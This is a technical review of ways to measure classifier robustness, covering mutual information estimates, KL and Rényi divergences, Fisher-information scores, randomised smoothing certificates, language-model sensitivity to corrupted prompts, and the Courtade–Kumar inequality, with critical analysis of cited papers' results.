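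Adding random noise to the network makes the true information finite. Goldfeld and colleagues added normally distributed noise to every hidden unit of a network that classifies handwritten digits. With a standard deviation of up to 0.1, the network made about 50 errors on its validation set, as it did without noise, but at 0.5 it made 2,200. The information is still hard to estimate, because the number of samples any good estimator needs grows exponentially with the size of the layer. In one of their experiments, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples, although 4 million gave stable results. Noise also makes the measure depend on the scale of a layer's outputs. Multiplying the outputs by ten before adding the noise has the same effect as using a tenth of the noise, so testers would have to agree on a noise level for each network.

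### MINE and the search for the worst shift

Zhu and colleagues used the mutual information neural estimator (MINE). It trains a second network, T, to give high scores to genuine pairs of an image and its representation, and low scores to pairs in which the representation belongs to another image. The estimate is the largest value that training can find for

average of T over genuine pairs − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs).

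With exact averages, this expression never exceeds the true mutual information, whatever T is, so a poorly trained T gives an estimate that is too low. Suppose a representation records only which of four equally common groups an image belongs to, so that it carries ln 4 = 1.39 nats. If T gives 2 to pairs that match and 0 to pairs that don't, the estimate is 2 − ln((e² + 3)/4) = 1.05 nats. Raising the score for a match to 5 increases the estimate to 1.37 nats. With finite samples the estimate can also be too high, for instance if T overfits the training pairs, so Zhu and colleagues compute the final estimate on separate test images.

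The search for the worst shift runs PGD on the images to reduce this estimate, and retrains T between rounds of the attack. Like any other adversarial attack, it may miss the shift that destroys the most information, which would make the measured value too high. The attack can also make the value too low. T stays fixed in the final test while the attack alters the images, so the attack can lower the estimate by finding images that T scores badly, even if the representation still identifies them perfectly.

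The reported caps on adversarial accuracy are not proven. The theorem needs an upper limit on the worst-case information. The exact information under any single shift would be one, because the worst shift leaves no more than that, but MINE gives only a lower limit on the information under the shift tested. That lower limit could be above or below the worst-case information, so a network's adversarial accuracy could exceed its reported cap without contradicting the theorem.

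The same experiments give evidence that the estimates are too low. Zhu and colleagues report that the logit layers of ordinarily trained networks carried at most 1.25 nats about unaltered images. But the ordinarily trained simple network in their comparison classified 86.3% of unaltered images correctly, which requires at least 1.60 nats by the exact form of Fano's inequality. Even the simplified formula would limit ordinary accuracy to 84.4% at 1.25 nats.

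More data would not turn the estimates into guarantees, because inputs too rare to appear in a sample can carry any amount of information, so samples alone never establish an upper bound. The sample size also limits how high a lower bound one can establish. A representation with 100 million equally likely values carries 18.4 nats, but a sample of 10,000 images will more often than not contain no repeated value, as would a sample from a source with infinite information. This second limit hardly matters with ten classes, because 2.3 nats are enough to identify the label.

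### The information bottleneck

Another line of research treats information about the input as a weakness. The information bottleneck principle holds that a good representation keeps what is relevant to the label and discards everything else. Training then minimises

I(X;Z) − λ I(Y;Z),

where Z is the representation and λ sets how much the label matters. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *InfoAT*, apply the principle to adversarial training. They report that images with high mutual information between input and representation are easier to attack and need smaller perturbations. In their view, such representations retain redundant details that an attacker can exploit. Their method, InfoAT, gives these images more weight in training.

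This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues because the two papers measure different things. MINE needs many samples and cannot score a single image, so InfoAT uses the entropy of the network's class scores for that image. The justification is that the input determines the prediction, so the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the prediction. But that entropy describes how predictions vary across images, whereas InfoAT computes how evenly the scores for one image are spread over the classes.

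Treating the scores as probabilities from which the network draws its answer reverses the relation. With ten classes that are equally common on average, an image contributes ln 10 minus its own entropy to the mutual information. The photograph of a 7 with scores of 0.70 for "7", 0.25 for "1" and 0.05 spread over the other digits has an entropy of 0.85 nats, so it contributes 1.45 nats. An image with a score of 0.99 for one digit has an entropy of 0.08 nats and contributes 2.22. InfoAT selects images whose scores are split between digits. Such images tend to lie close to a class boundary, where a small perturbation can change the prediction, and this explains the reported pattern without reference to redundant detail.

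The training method also penalizes information less than the principle suggests, because its loss rewards high entropy on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, InfoAT scored 57.95% against twenty steps of PGD, compared with 53.92% for TRADES, an older form of adversarial training. Most of this apparent gain in robustness disappeared under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, where InfoAT scored 49.67% and TRADES 49.59%.

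### Information about the label and the remainder

The two views are easier to reconcile after splitting the information into two parts. For any representation computed from the input alone,

I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y).

The first part is information about the label. The rest is what the representation reveals about the input to someone who already knows the label, such as the background colour or handwriting style. The same equation holds for shifted inputs. Fano's inequality requires only the first part, so replacing the total with the least label information that remains under any shift would give a tighter cap on accuracy. In the example with digits and colours, the representation that records only the colour would then have zero label information and, with the exact form of the inequality, a cap of 10%.

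Advocates of the bottleneck want the remainder to be small, which doesn't conflict with keeping the label information high under attack. But the remainder does harm only when the classifier relies on it. If a representation stores the digit and the colour in separate numbers, a classifier can ignore the colour. It may rely on the colour, however, when there are few training examples or when colours and digits happen to be correlated in them.

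Adversarial training can appear to increase or decrease the information a network carries, depending on what is measured. Zhang, Qian and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks extract less information from their inputs, whereas Zhu and colleagues estimated more at the logit layer, up to 1.75 nats compared with 1.25. A robust network could discard texture in its early layers and still have logits that carry more information about the class. These measurements can't confirm that explanation, because neither separates information about the label from other information about the input.

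Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation*, divide the information differently. An attacked image is the sum of an original image X and a perturbation N. If Z is the network's output for the attacked image, they approximate its information about that image by

I(X + N; Z) ≈ I(X;Z) + I(N;Z).

They train networks to increase the first term, which they call natural mutual information, and to reduce the second, which they call adversarial mutual information.

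The approximation assumes that the image X and the perturbation N contribute separately to the output Z. But an attack without a random start computes N from the image and its label. If the image determines the label, it also determines N, so I(X;Z) already includes all the information N carries about Z. Adding the two terms then counts that information twice. The training method may still help despite this double counting.

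Zhou and colleagues did, however, directly test maximising the total information. They added a term, modelled on the work of Zhu and colleagues, to standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 to maximise the total information on attacked images. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 39.01% to 36.05%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83.39% to 80.32%. The two-term method reached 39.26% under AutoAttack, only 0.25 points above standard adversarial training. This is only one group's implementation of a rival idea, but the drop is what one would expect if part of the added information concerned the perturbation instead of the label.

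More recently, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, replaced the total I(X;Z) with a measure based on synergy, the information that features provide only in combination. For example, if an output is 1 exactly when two random bits differ, the bits together determine the output but individually provide no information about it. For each input feature, the new measure adds the information that the feature carries by itself to the information that all the others carry without it, and averages these sums over the features. This information is about a reweighted combination of predictions and labels that emphasises correct predictions, rather than about the representation. The measure is lower when correct answers depend on many features together.

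Westphal and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits that a single-step attack had altered with different strengths. The standard measure hardly differed between weak and strong attacks. The new one fell during training when the attack was weak and stayed high when it was strong. However, the strong attack could change each pixel by up to 1.0, the full brightness range, which is enough to make every image the same and largely prevented the networks from learning. The new measure therefore distinguished networks that learned the task from networks that didn't, which accuracy also does. Westphal and colleagues note that predictions, labels and target coincide once training accuracy is perfect. The new measure then depends only on the data, so it would give a fragile network and a robust one the same value on the same images.

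## How far the output distribution moves: divergences, Fisher information and certificates

A tester can also measure how far a fault moves the classifier's output by comparing the scores for an undamaged image with those for a damaged version. This comparison needs no labels and detects changes too small to alter the predicted class.

### Divergences between two sets of scores

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p₁, p₂, … are the scores for the undamaged image and q₁, q₂, … those for the damaged one, then

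KL(p‖q) = Σ p_k ln(p_k/q_k).

It is zero when the two sets of scores are identical, and it has no upper limit. In the example of the dirty lens, the score for "7" fell from 0.70 to 0.50, the score for "1" rose from 0.25 to 0.45, and the other digits kept theirs. The divergence is

0.70 ln(0.70/0.50) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.45) = 0.089 nats.

The order matters, since KL(q‖p) is 0.096 nats.

The Rényi divergence adds an adjustable order α, a positive number other than 1:

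D_α(p‖q) = ln(Σ p_k^α q_k^(1−α)) / (α − 1).

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. Higher orders give more weight to the classes whose scores fell by the largest factor, and as α goes to infinity only the largest factor counts. For the dirty lens, the divergence is 0.156 nats at α = 2 and approaches ln(0.70/0.50) = 0.336 nats as α grows.

Neither divergence shows whether the prediction changed. If the scores for two classes go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the prediction flips but the KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats. If they go from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.60 and 0.40, the prediction stays the same and the divergence is 0.46 nats, more than 500 times as large.

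A large divergence is sometimes the right response to a fault. When the faulty camera delivers a black frame, a good classifier should drop from 99% confidence in one digit to 10% for each of the ten, a divergence of 2.2 nats. A classifier that ignores its input has a divergence of zero. Low divergence is therefore desirable only for faults that leave the digit readable.

### Fisher information of the input

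For small perturbations, a single matrix determines the KL divergence in every direction. Write p_k(x) for the score of class k on image x, g_k for the gradient of ln p_k with respect to the pixels, and H_k for the matrix of its second derivatives. After a small perturbation δ,

ln p_k(x + δ) ≈ ln p_k(x) + g_kᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_kδ.

Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

KL ≈ −(Σ p_k g_k)ᵀδ − ½ δᵀ(Σ p_k H_k)δ.

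The first term vanishes. Since p_k g_k is the gradient of p_k, and the scores always add up to one, these gradients add up to zero. In the second term, p_k H_k equals the second derivatives of p_k minus p_k g_k g_kᵀ. The second derivatives also add up to zero, which leaves

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = Σ p_k g_k g_kᵀ.

F is the Fisher information of the input. Its largest eigenvalue, which equals its spectral norm ‖F‖, measures the output's sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. Among perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of ε, the one along the corresponding eigenvector moves the output distribution furthest, by about ½ε²‖F‖.

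For a network that turns raw scores into probabilities in the usual way, F can also be written as

F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J,

where J contains the gradients of the raw scores. The outer factors depend on how fast the raw scores change as the pixels change. The middle factor is close to zero when one class has almost all the probability, so F can be small either because the raw scores are stable or because the network is very confident.

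### The spectral norm as a robustness score

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes two scores that are based on this matrix and don't require an attack. One is the average of ‖F‖ over a set of images, where lower is better, and the other is the average of 1/‖F‖, where higher is better.

For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, F has about 23 billion entries. But it is a sum of one term per class, so with ten classes its non-zero eigenvalues are also eigenvalues of a 10 × 10 matrix. A program can build this smaller matrix from the dot products of ten gradients, weighted by the class probabilities, and find its largest eigenvalue directly. For larger numbers of classes, Zhang and colleagues use power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix until the vector aligns with the top eigenvector. A third method tries many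 random directions and keeps the largest value it finds.

Random directions give poor estimates in high-dimensional spaces, because nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the one that matters. In a test with ten classes, 10,000 dimensions and 1,000 random vectors, the estimate was off by 14% with the small matrix and by 99.8% with the large one. A tester who can't compute gradients faces the same difficulty as with the large matrix. In that case, Zhang and colleagues estimate F from how much the output changes when they shift the image slightly in random directions. For one network on CIFAR-100, this gave 0.0032, compared with 0.73 from the gradients.

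To check that the scores respond to robustness, they trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The adversarial training used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small perturbation by minimising its ℓ2 norm plus a penalty that disappears once the classifier errs. On 500 images, adversarial training raised the average of 1/‖F‖ from 46.46 to 186.46 and lowered the average of ‖F‖ by 66%, from 2.38 to 0.82. The attack's success rate fell by 68%, from 93.64% to 29.60%.

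Zhang and colleagues emphasise how close these last two reductions are, but one is a change in sensitivity and the other a change in the share of images on which an attack succeeds, so there is no reason to expect equal percentages. After the training, PGD with twenty steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 still succeeded on 86.67% of the images. They set this result aside because the training had used a different attack. It is still relevant, because a robustness score that doesn't depend on an attack should not reflect only the attack used in training. However, the PGD budget allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 12.2 on these enlarged images, far larger than the small perturbations that F describes.

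They also compared three convolutional networks and a vision transformer (ViT-B-16) on CIFAR-10. The table includes their version of CLEVER, a score Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018. This version is the largest gradient norm found near the image, so lower is better.

| Network | CLEVER | Carlini–Wagner success | PGD success | Average ‖F‖ | Average 1/‖F‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.93 | 54.55% | 94.81% | 2.18 | 5.16 |
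| ResNet18 | 1.99 | 22.97% | 89.19% | 0.77 | 124.61 |
| ViT-B-16 | 1.35 | 39.39% | 96.97% | 0.61 | 77.36 |
| VGG16 | 1.11 | 14.29% | 55.95% | 0.09 | 97,685.6 |

The average of ‖F‖ ranks the networks in the same order as CLEVER, and the average of 1/‖F‖ ranks them in the same order as the Carlini–Wagner attack. The transformer is therefore more robust than ResNet18 according to the first Fisher score but less robust according to the second. The match with CLEVER is unsurprising because both scores are built from gradients at or near the image. An exact match among four networks is also weak evidence for a score.

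The disagreement comes from averaging. Suppose ‖F‖ is 0.1 on one image and 0.0001 on another. The average of ‖F‖ is about 0.05, and the average of 1/‖F‖ is 5,005. A network with ‖F‖ = 0.05 on both images has about the same average norm, but its average inverse is only 20. The average inverse depends almost entirely on the images with the smallest norms. VGG16 is an extreme case. Its average norm is 0.09, which would give an average inverse of about 11 if every image had the same norm, but the reported figure is nearly 98,000.

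The scores also rank data sets differently. For ResNet18, the average of ‖F‖ is 0.73 on CIFAR-100 and 5.95 on a set of chest X-rays, which indicates more robustness on CIFAR-100. The average of 1/‖F‖ is 5.69 on CIFAR-100 and 36.28 on the X-rays, which indicates the opposite, and the Carlini–Wagner attack also succeeded less often on the X-rays. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report that their metrics consistently show more robustness on CIFAR-100.

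Zhang and colleagues present their scores as a diagnostic tool that helps explain why a network is vulnerable, not as a replacement for attack-based measures. Computing the average of ‖F‖ from gradients on CIFAR-100 took about three times as long as twenty-step PGD for ResNet18 and 1.3 times as long for the transformer.

### Rescaling the scores

Unlike adversarial accuracy, the Fisher scores change when someone multiplies all the raw scores by the same positive number.

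In a two-class example, an image's predicted class has a raw score 2 higher than the other class, and this margin falls by 1 for each unit the image moves in the most sensitive direction. An attacker therefore needs a perturbation of length 2 to reach the class boundary. The predicted class has probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88, and with two classes ‖F‖ is p(1 − p) times the squared gradient norm of the margin. The table shows the effect of rescaling the raw scores.

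| | Original scores | Scores × 5 | Scores ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Gradient norm of the margin | 1 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Distance to the boundary | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ‖F‖ | 0.105 | 0.0011 | 0.0025 |
| 1/‖F‖ | 9.5 | 881 | 404 |
| KL divergence at the boundary, from F | 0.21 | 0.0023 | 0.0050 |
| KL divergence at the boundary, exact | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.0050 |

Multiplying the classifier's scores by 5 makes it look 93 times more robust by the inverse norm, and dividing them by 10 makes it look 42 times more robust. Neither rescaling changes the perturbation an attacker needs.

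The second-order approximation fails badly for the confident version. Both classes have a probability of 50% at the boundary, so the output of a network that started out almost certain has moved further than that of one that started at 88%. The exact divergence rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats, while the value computed from F falls to 0.0023. F describes only the immediate surroundings of the image, where the confident network's output is nearly flat, and doesn't capture the steep change closer to the boundary. Gradient masking can therefore distort a score based on F, just as it distorts the results of the attacks that the score is meant to avoid.

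Zhang and colleagues take high confidence as a sign of a stable region. But Galloway and colleagues trained a house-number network without weight decay, and it was fully confident even about fooling images made for the other network.

CLEVER in its original form avoids the problem. It samples points around the image, takes the largest gradient norm, corrects it statistically for steeper points that the sample missed, and divides the margin by the result. In the example, this gives 2/1 = 2 before rescaling and 10/5 = 2 afterwards, which is the distance to the boundary. Zhang and colleagues use the name CLEVER for the gradient norm alone, which rises from 1 to 5. Even the original score is only an estimate, because the network may be steeper somewhere than the samples suggest.

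A tester could partly correct the Fisher scores by first rescaling each network's raw scores to best fit the same validation images. The three versions in the table would then get the same value. But this correction uses labels, and it wouldn't help with networks that are overconfident on some images and underconfident on others.

### Randomised smoothing

Adding random noise to a classifier makes it possible to prove claims about all perturbations up to a certain size. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turn any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. For each image, g returns the class that f chooses most often when normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value. If f classifies 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph as "7", then g returns "7".

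Suppose that f returns the top class with a probability of at least p, which is above one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer of g. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 means that a standard normal variable is below 1.28 in 90% of cases. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

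The proof is based on the worst case for a given perturbation among all base classifiers that return "7" for at least 90% of the noisy copies. This worst-case classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation, which follows from an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the best test for telling two distributions apart. When the image moves a distance r towards that boundary, the share of copies read as "7" falls from Φ(1.28) to Φ(1.28 − r/σ). This share is 61% at r = 0.5 and 50% at r = 0.64, where g may change its answer.

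R is also the largest radius anyone can prove from p alone, because the classifier with the flat boundary has the same p and changes its answer just beyond R. A tester who knows more about the network might certify a larger radius.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then another 100,000 to get a lower bound on its probability. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. With 100,000 copies, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, because the lower bound on p is only about 0.99993 even if every copy gets the same answer.

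On ImageNet, they certified 49% of the test images at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and 12% at a radius of 3 with σ = 1. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

The certificate holds only for the smoothed classifier g. Even if the base classifier f classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "7", it may classify the original photograph differently, so someone who certifies g and then deploys f to save time has no guarantee. Running g also involves sampling, and an attacker who can't change its answer may still bring the vote so close to a tie that the program abstains.

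Rescaling the raw scores, on the other hand, doesn't change the radius, which depends only on which class f picks for each noisy copy. Like the other measures in this group, the radius doesn't use the true label, and a classifier that always gives the same answer has an infinite radius. A tester uses the true labels only to compute certified accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues try to relate this radius to their matrix, but their inequality is in the wrong direction for their purpose. It caps the expected radius at a multiple of √‖F‖, so a network with very low sensitivity could have only a tiny radius. Their derivation also replaces the runner-up's probability with the predicted class's probability after the perturbation, which is a different quantity.

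### Certificates from divergences

*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) used Rényi divergence to derive a smaller radius than the exact one Cohen and colleagues later found. Its method has three steps, which are easiest to follow with the KL divergence.

1. Find how far the perturbation moves the noisy input. For two normal distributions with the same σ whose centres are a distance r apart, the KL divergence is r²/(2σ²) in either order. The Rényi divergence of order α is α times as large.
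2. Apply the data processing inequality in its version for divergences. No computation can increase the divergence between two distributions, so the base classifier's answers for the two noisy images differ by at most r²/(2σ²), however complicated the network is.
3. Find how far the answers must move before the smoothed classifier can change its mind, and solve for r.

With p = 0.9 for the top class and 0.1 for the runner-up, the answers must move at least as far as an even split. The divergence of the even split from the original probabilities is

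½ ln(0.5/0.9) + ½ ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511 nats.

With σ = 0.5, a perturbation of size r produces a KL divergence of 2r² nats. The answer is therefore safe as long as 2r² is below 0.511, which gives a radius of 0.51, compared with 0.64 by the exact argument. Choosing the best Rényi order, about 1.5, raises the radius from 0.51 to only 0.52. Taking the KL divergence in the other order gives a radius of only 0.43.

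| Probability of the top class | Exact radius, σ = 0.5 | Radius from KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 | 1.17 |

The KL radius is a fifth to a quarter smaller because it summarizes the relationship between the two noise distributions in a single number. Both radii are valid guarantees, unlike the caps on accuracy that Zhu and colleagues computed from estimates of worst-case mutual information. Here the divergence of the inputs follows from a formula, which avoids estimating information in a space with thousands of dimensions.

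*Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) defines a classifier randomized by added noise as robust if no allowed perturbation shifts the distribution of its answers by more than a fixed divergence. The paper favours Rényi divergence because it gives a strong enough guarantee and is easy to compute for noise from the exponential family, a large class of distributions that includes the normal distribution.

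A follow-up, *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021), uses such limits to bound the difference between the error rates with and without an attack. The principle is simple for one image. If the classifier errs with probability e and the perturbation moves its answers by at most D nats at order α, then its error probability under attack is at most

(e^D × e)^((α−1)/α),

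where the e in e^D is the base of the natural logarithm. Suppose the error probability is 5%, the noise has σ = 0.5 and the perturbation has length 0.25. At order 2, D is 0.25 and the limit is 25%. At order 5, D is 0.625 and the limit is 15%. The exact worst case, from the flat-boundary argument, is 12.6%.

The advantage of divergences is that they cover cases where the exact argument is hard to carry out. As *CRFL* (2021) explains, Dvijotham and colleagues showed in 2020 how to do this for any f-divergence, a family defined by

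D_f(ν‖ρ) = Σ ρ f(ν/ρ)

with a convex function f. Choosing f(u) = u ln u gives the KL divergence. The tester considers every distribution ν within a given divergence of the original noise distribution ρ and finds the one that is worst for the classifier. This is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods solve efficiently, and for the KL divergence there is a closed formula. *CRFL* uses the same method with noise on a network's weights instead of its inputs, to certify models that many participants train together.

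*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) extends the approach to attackers who tamper with the training data. The exact argument requires the ratio of the two noise distributions at every point. When the noise also includes a random choice of training examples, that ratio becomes a sum over an enormous number of combinations, and each new threat model needs its own derivation by hand. With f-divergences, a program can construct the conditions for a certificate.

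### Language models on corrupted prompts

A language model that writes text is also a kind of classifier. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Comparing these probabilities for a clean and a corrupted prompt measures how far the output shifts, without needing to know the correct answer.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, did this for 18 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They took 1,000 sentences from five data sets, including news, encyclopedia articles and film reviews, and corrupted up to half of each sentence by either deleting random words or replacing random characters. They then measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two next-token distributions, which is the mean of their KL divergences from their average. It doesn't depend on the order of the two distributions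 and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For the scores in the dirty-lens example, it is 0.023.

The models responded similarly to noise. Tao and colleagues subtracted the divergence from 1 and plotted the result against the noise rate. On average, the curves of different models varied by 2.0% of their mean when words were missing and by 4.8% when characters were wrong. The choice of model explained only 0.7% of the variation between individual measurements for missing words and 4.6% for wrong characters. Even with wrong characters, the average curve of the other models predicted a model's divergence with a mean error of 3.5%.

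They attribute the difference between the two kinds of noise to tokenization. Deleting a word removes only its own tokens, whereas changing one character can make the tokenizer split the word into several unrelated pieces, and every model family splits words differently. At the same noise rate, wrong characters disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as missing words did. But the same rate is more severe for characters, because getting 10% of characters wrong puts an error in about 41% of five-letter words, while deleting 10% of words affects only those words.

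The size of the contrast also depends on whether the divergences are normalized. When Tao and colleagues divided each model's divergence by the level at which it saturates, the variation between models was 5.7% for missing words and 7.0% for wrong characters, a much smaller gap than without normalization.

The score hardly differs between the 18 models, so it can't rank them reliably. The models may be about equally sensitive to missing words, but equal output shifts don't imply equally good answers. Deleting "not" from a sentence should change what comes next, and the divergence counts that change the same way it counts a mistake. Tao and colleagues warn that their predictions don't guarantee the accuracy of a model's top answer.

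Further training on noisy text reduced the shift. With 10% of the characters wrong, the average divergence in a group of models fell from 0.30 to 0.17 nats. In a separate test on labelled film reviews, training a 7-billion-parameter model on noisy text raised its accuracy by 5%, 6% and 19% at noise rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Gains were smaller on tasks where the shift rarely changed the top answer.

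Different output measures can rank the same faults differently. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 300 passages in six ways and recorded two quantities for GPT-2, an early language model. One was the edit distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the texts the model generated from the clean and corrupted prompts. The other was the negative log-likelihood, which rises as the model assigns the text a lower probability.

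| Corruption | Rate | Change in generated text | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 3.92 |
| Random characters | 30% | 0.883 | 7.21 |
| Random characters | 50% | 0.932 | 6.73 |
| Random tokens | 30% | 0.577 | 8.57 |
| Random tokens | 50% | 0.669 | 10.24 |

Random characters changed the generated text more than random tokens did, but raised the negative log-likelihood less. With random characters, the log-likelihood improved between 30% and 50% corruption, although the generated text moved further from the original. Chan and colleagues conclude that robustness claims based on a single measure can mislead.

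Tao and colleagues needed the full next-token distribution, which commercial services usually don't provide. Other methods need only the answers. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) collects repeated answers to the original prompt to measure how much they vary by chance, and tests whether a changed prompt shifts them further. In one example, smaller models gave noticeably different answers to a health question when the prompt assigned them different roles.

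*What Did I Do Wrong?* (2024) measures a model's sensitivity as the entropy of its answers across rephrasings of the same prompt. If a model labels an e-mail "spam" for nine of ten rephrasings and "not spam" for one, its sensitivity is 0.469 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it answers "spam" all ten times, its sensitivity is zero, even if the e-mail is not spam. A second measure, consistency, uses the true classes to compare how rephrasing affects different examples of the same class.

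*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) takes the local approach, using a Taylor expansion of the next token's log-probability to derive an upper bound. This bound correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. Like Fisher information, however, the expansion is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a word can be a large change.

Entropy can partly predict accuracy when some of the input is missing. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) removed part of the context that models needed to answer questions. With half the context left, the entropy of the answers explained 24% of the variation in accuracy, and the models' confidence explained 19%. Confidence did worse partly because models were sometimes sure of an answer that was consistently wrong.

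## Random faults and chosen faults

Tao and colleagues deleted words and replaced characters at random. An attacker would instead delete the word whose loss does the most harm, such as the "not" in a film review. The same classifiers can rank in opposite orders on random and chosen faults, whether the scores are in bits or percentages.

### Combining inputs and combining faults

A table can record how a classifier handles faults, with a row for every test input, a column for every possible fault, and a mark in each cell for whether the classifier is right. A robustness score reduces this table to one number, so the tester has to decide how to combine the results across faults and across inputs.

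Suppose there are 100 equally likely faults. Classifier A fails on each image under exactly one fault. Classifier B fails on one image in ten under 50 of the faults, and never fails on the other images. Averaged over all pairs of image and fault, A is right 99% of the time and B 95%. Adversarial accuracy is the average over images under the worst fault for each image, which is 0% for A and 90% for B.

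Nearly all scores average over inputs, because a score based on the worst input would be zero for any classifier that makes a single mistake. They differ mainly in how they treat faults. Corruption benchmarks average over faults too. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and fog, to ImageNet photographs at five severities. For each kind, it divides a network's errors by those of an older network, AlexNet, and then averages the 15 results. Label information under random faults is computed from a single confusion matrix that pools all the predictions, so a rare fault hardly changes any cell.

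Probabilistic robustness lies between the average and the worst case. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2019) estimates the probability that a random perturbation of a given input causes an error. If that probability is one in a billion, plain sampling needs billions of trials to estimate it. The paper's method draws random perturbations, keeps those closest to causing an error, generates new ones near these, and repeats. If every round keeps a tenth, nine rounds are enough to reach a probability of one in a billion.

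*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) counts an input as robust if the classifier is right under all but a small share of perturbations. If that share is 5%, A scores 100% and B scores 90%. As the tolerated share shrinks to zero, the score approaches adversarial accuracy.

| Score | Inputs | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Label information under random faults | Pooled in one confusion matrix | Pooled in the same matrix |
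| Corruption benchmark | Average | Average |
| Probabilistic robustness, Webb and colleagues | One at a time | Probability of an error |
| Probabilistic robustness, Robey and colleagues | Average | All but a tolerated share |
| Worst-case mutual information | Pooled | Worst joint shift of all inputs |
| Adversarial accuracy | Average | Worst fault for each input, estimated by attacks |
| Certified accuracy | Average | Worst fault for each input, limited by proof |

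### The Courtade–Kumar inequality

A Boolean function turns a string of bits into a single bit. It is about the simplest classifier there is, and for some Boolean functions one can work out both kinds of score by hand. Let X be a string of n independent fair bits, and let Y be a faulty copy in which each bit has flipped with probability p, independently of the others. The Courtade–Kumar inequality states that every function g with a one-bit output satisfies

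I(g(X);Y) ≤ 1 − h(p),

where h is again the entropy of a two-way chance. Copying one input bit and ignoring the rest attains this limit. X and Y are interchangeable here, so the inequality also limits how much an output computed from the faulty string can reveal about the clean one.

Courtade and Kumar conjectured the inequality in 2013 and verified it numerically for strings of up to seven bits. It is hard to prove because a function can depend on many bits jointly, as the parity of two bits depends on whether they differ. Samorodnitsky proved the conjecture for very noisy strings, and Yu proved it for functions that output 0 and 1 equally often, as long as p is at least 0.043. Javanmard and Woodruff's *Progress on the Courtade-Kumar Conjecture* (January 2026) still treats it as open, but proves a related limit on the sum of the information that the output shares with each noisy bit separately.

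Four groups produced proofs in September 2026. *Dictators are most informative* (Vu and Tran, 2026) and *The Most Informative Bit and Beyond* (Mahdavifar and Beirami, 2026) use similar methods. A "dictator" is a function that copies one input bit. For low noise, both papers show that if some function carried more information than a dictator, its lead could not shrink as the noise fell further. But without noise no function can have a lead, because a one-bit output carries at most one bit and a dictator already carries that much. So no function carries more information than a dictator at low noise. Both papers use separate estimates for high noise.

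*A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (Chen, Gohari and colleagues, 2026) tracks how uncertainty about the output grows with the noise. It splits the string one bit at a time, which reduces the problem for any n to a single inequality about pairs of random variables. It proves parts of this inequality by computer, dividing the range of parameters into boxes and bounding the inequality rigorously on each.

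The shortest of the four proofs is by Kramer and Saglam (2026), in *On the most informative Boolean function under noise*, and works by induction on the number of bits. It establishes a stronger limit that depends on μ, the share of strings for which the output is 1:

I ≤ (1 − 2p)² h(μ) − [(1 − 2p)² − (1 − h(p))] × 4μ(1 − μ).

At p = 0.1 and μ = ½, this gives 0.64 − 0.109 = 0.531 bits, which is the Courtade–Kumar limit. A function that outputs 1 for one string in eight can carry at most 0.348 − 0.048 = 0.30 bits.

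AI systems produced much of this work, so independent checking is more important. Chen and colleagues credit AI with most of the new ideas in their paper, and Mahdavifar and Beirami say AI systems generated their one-bit proof under the pair's direction. Kramer and Saglam worked with two language models.

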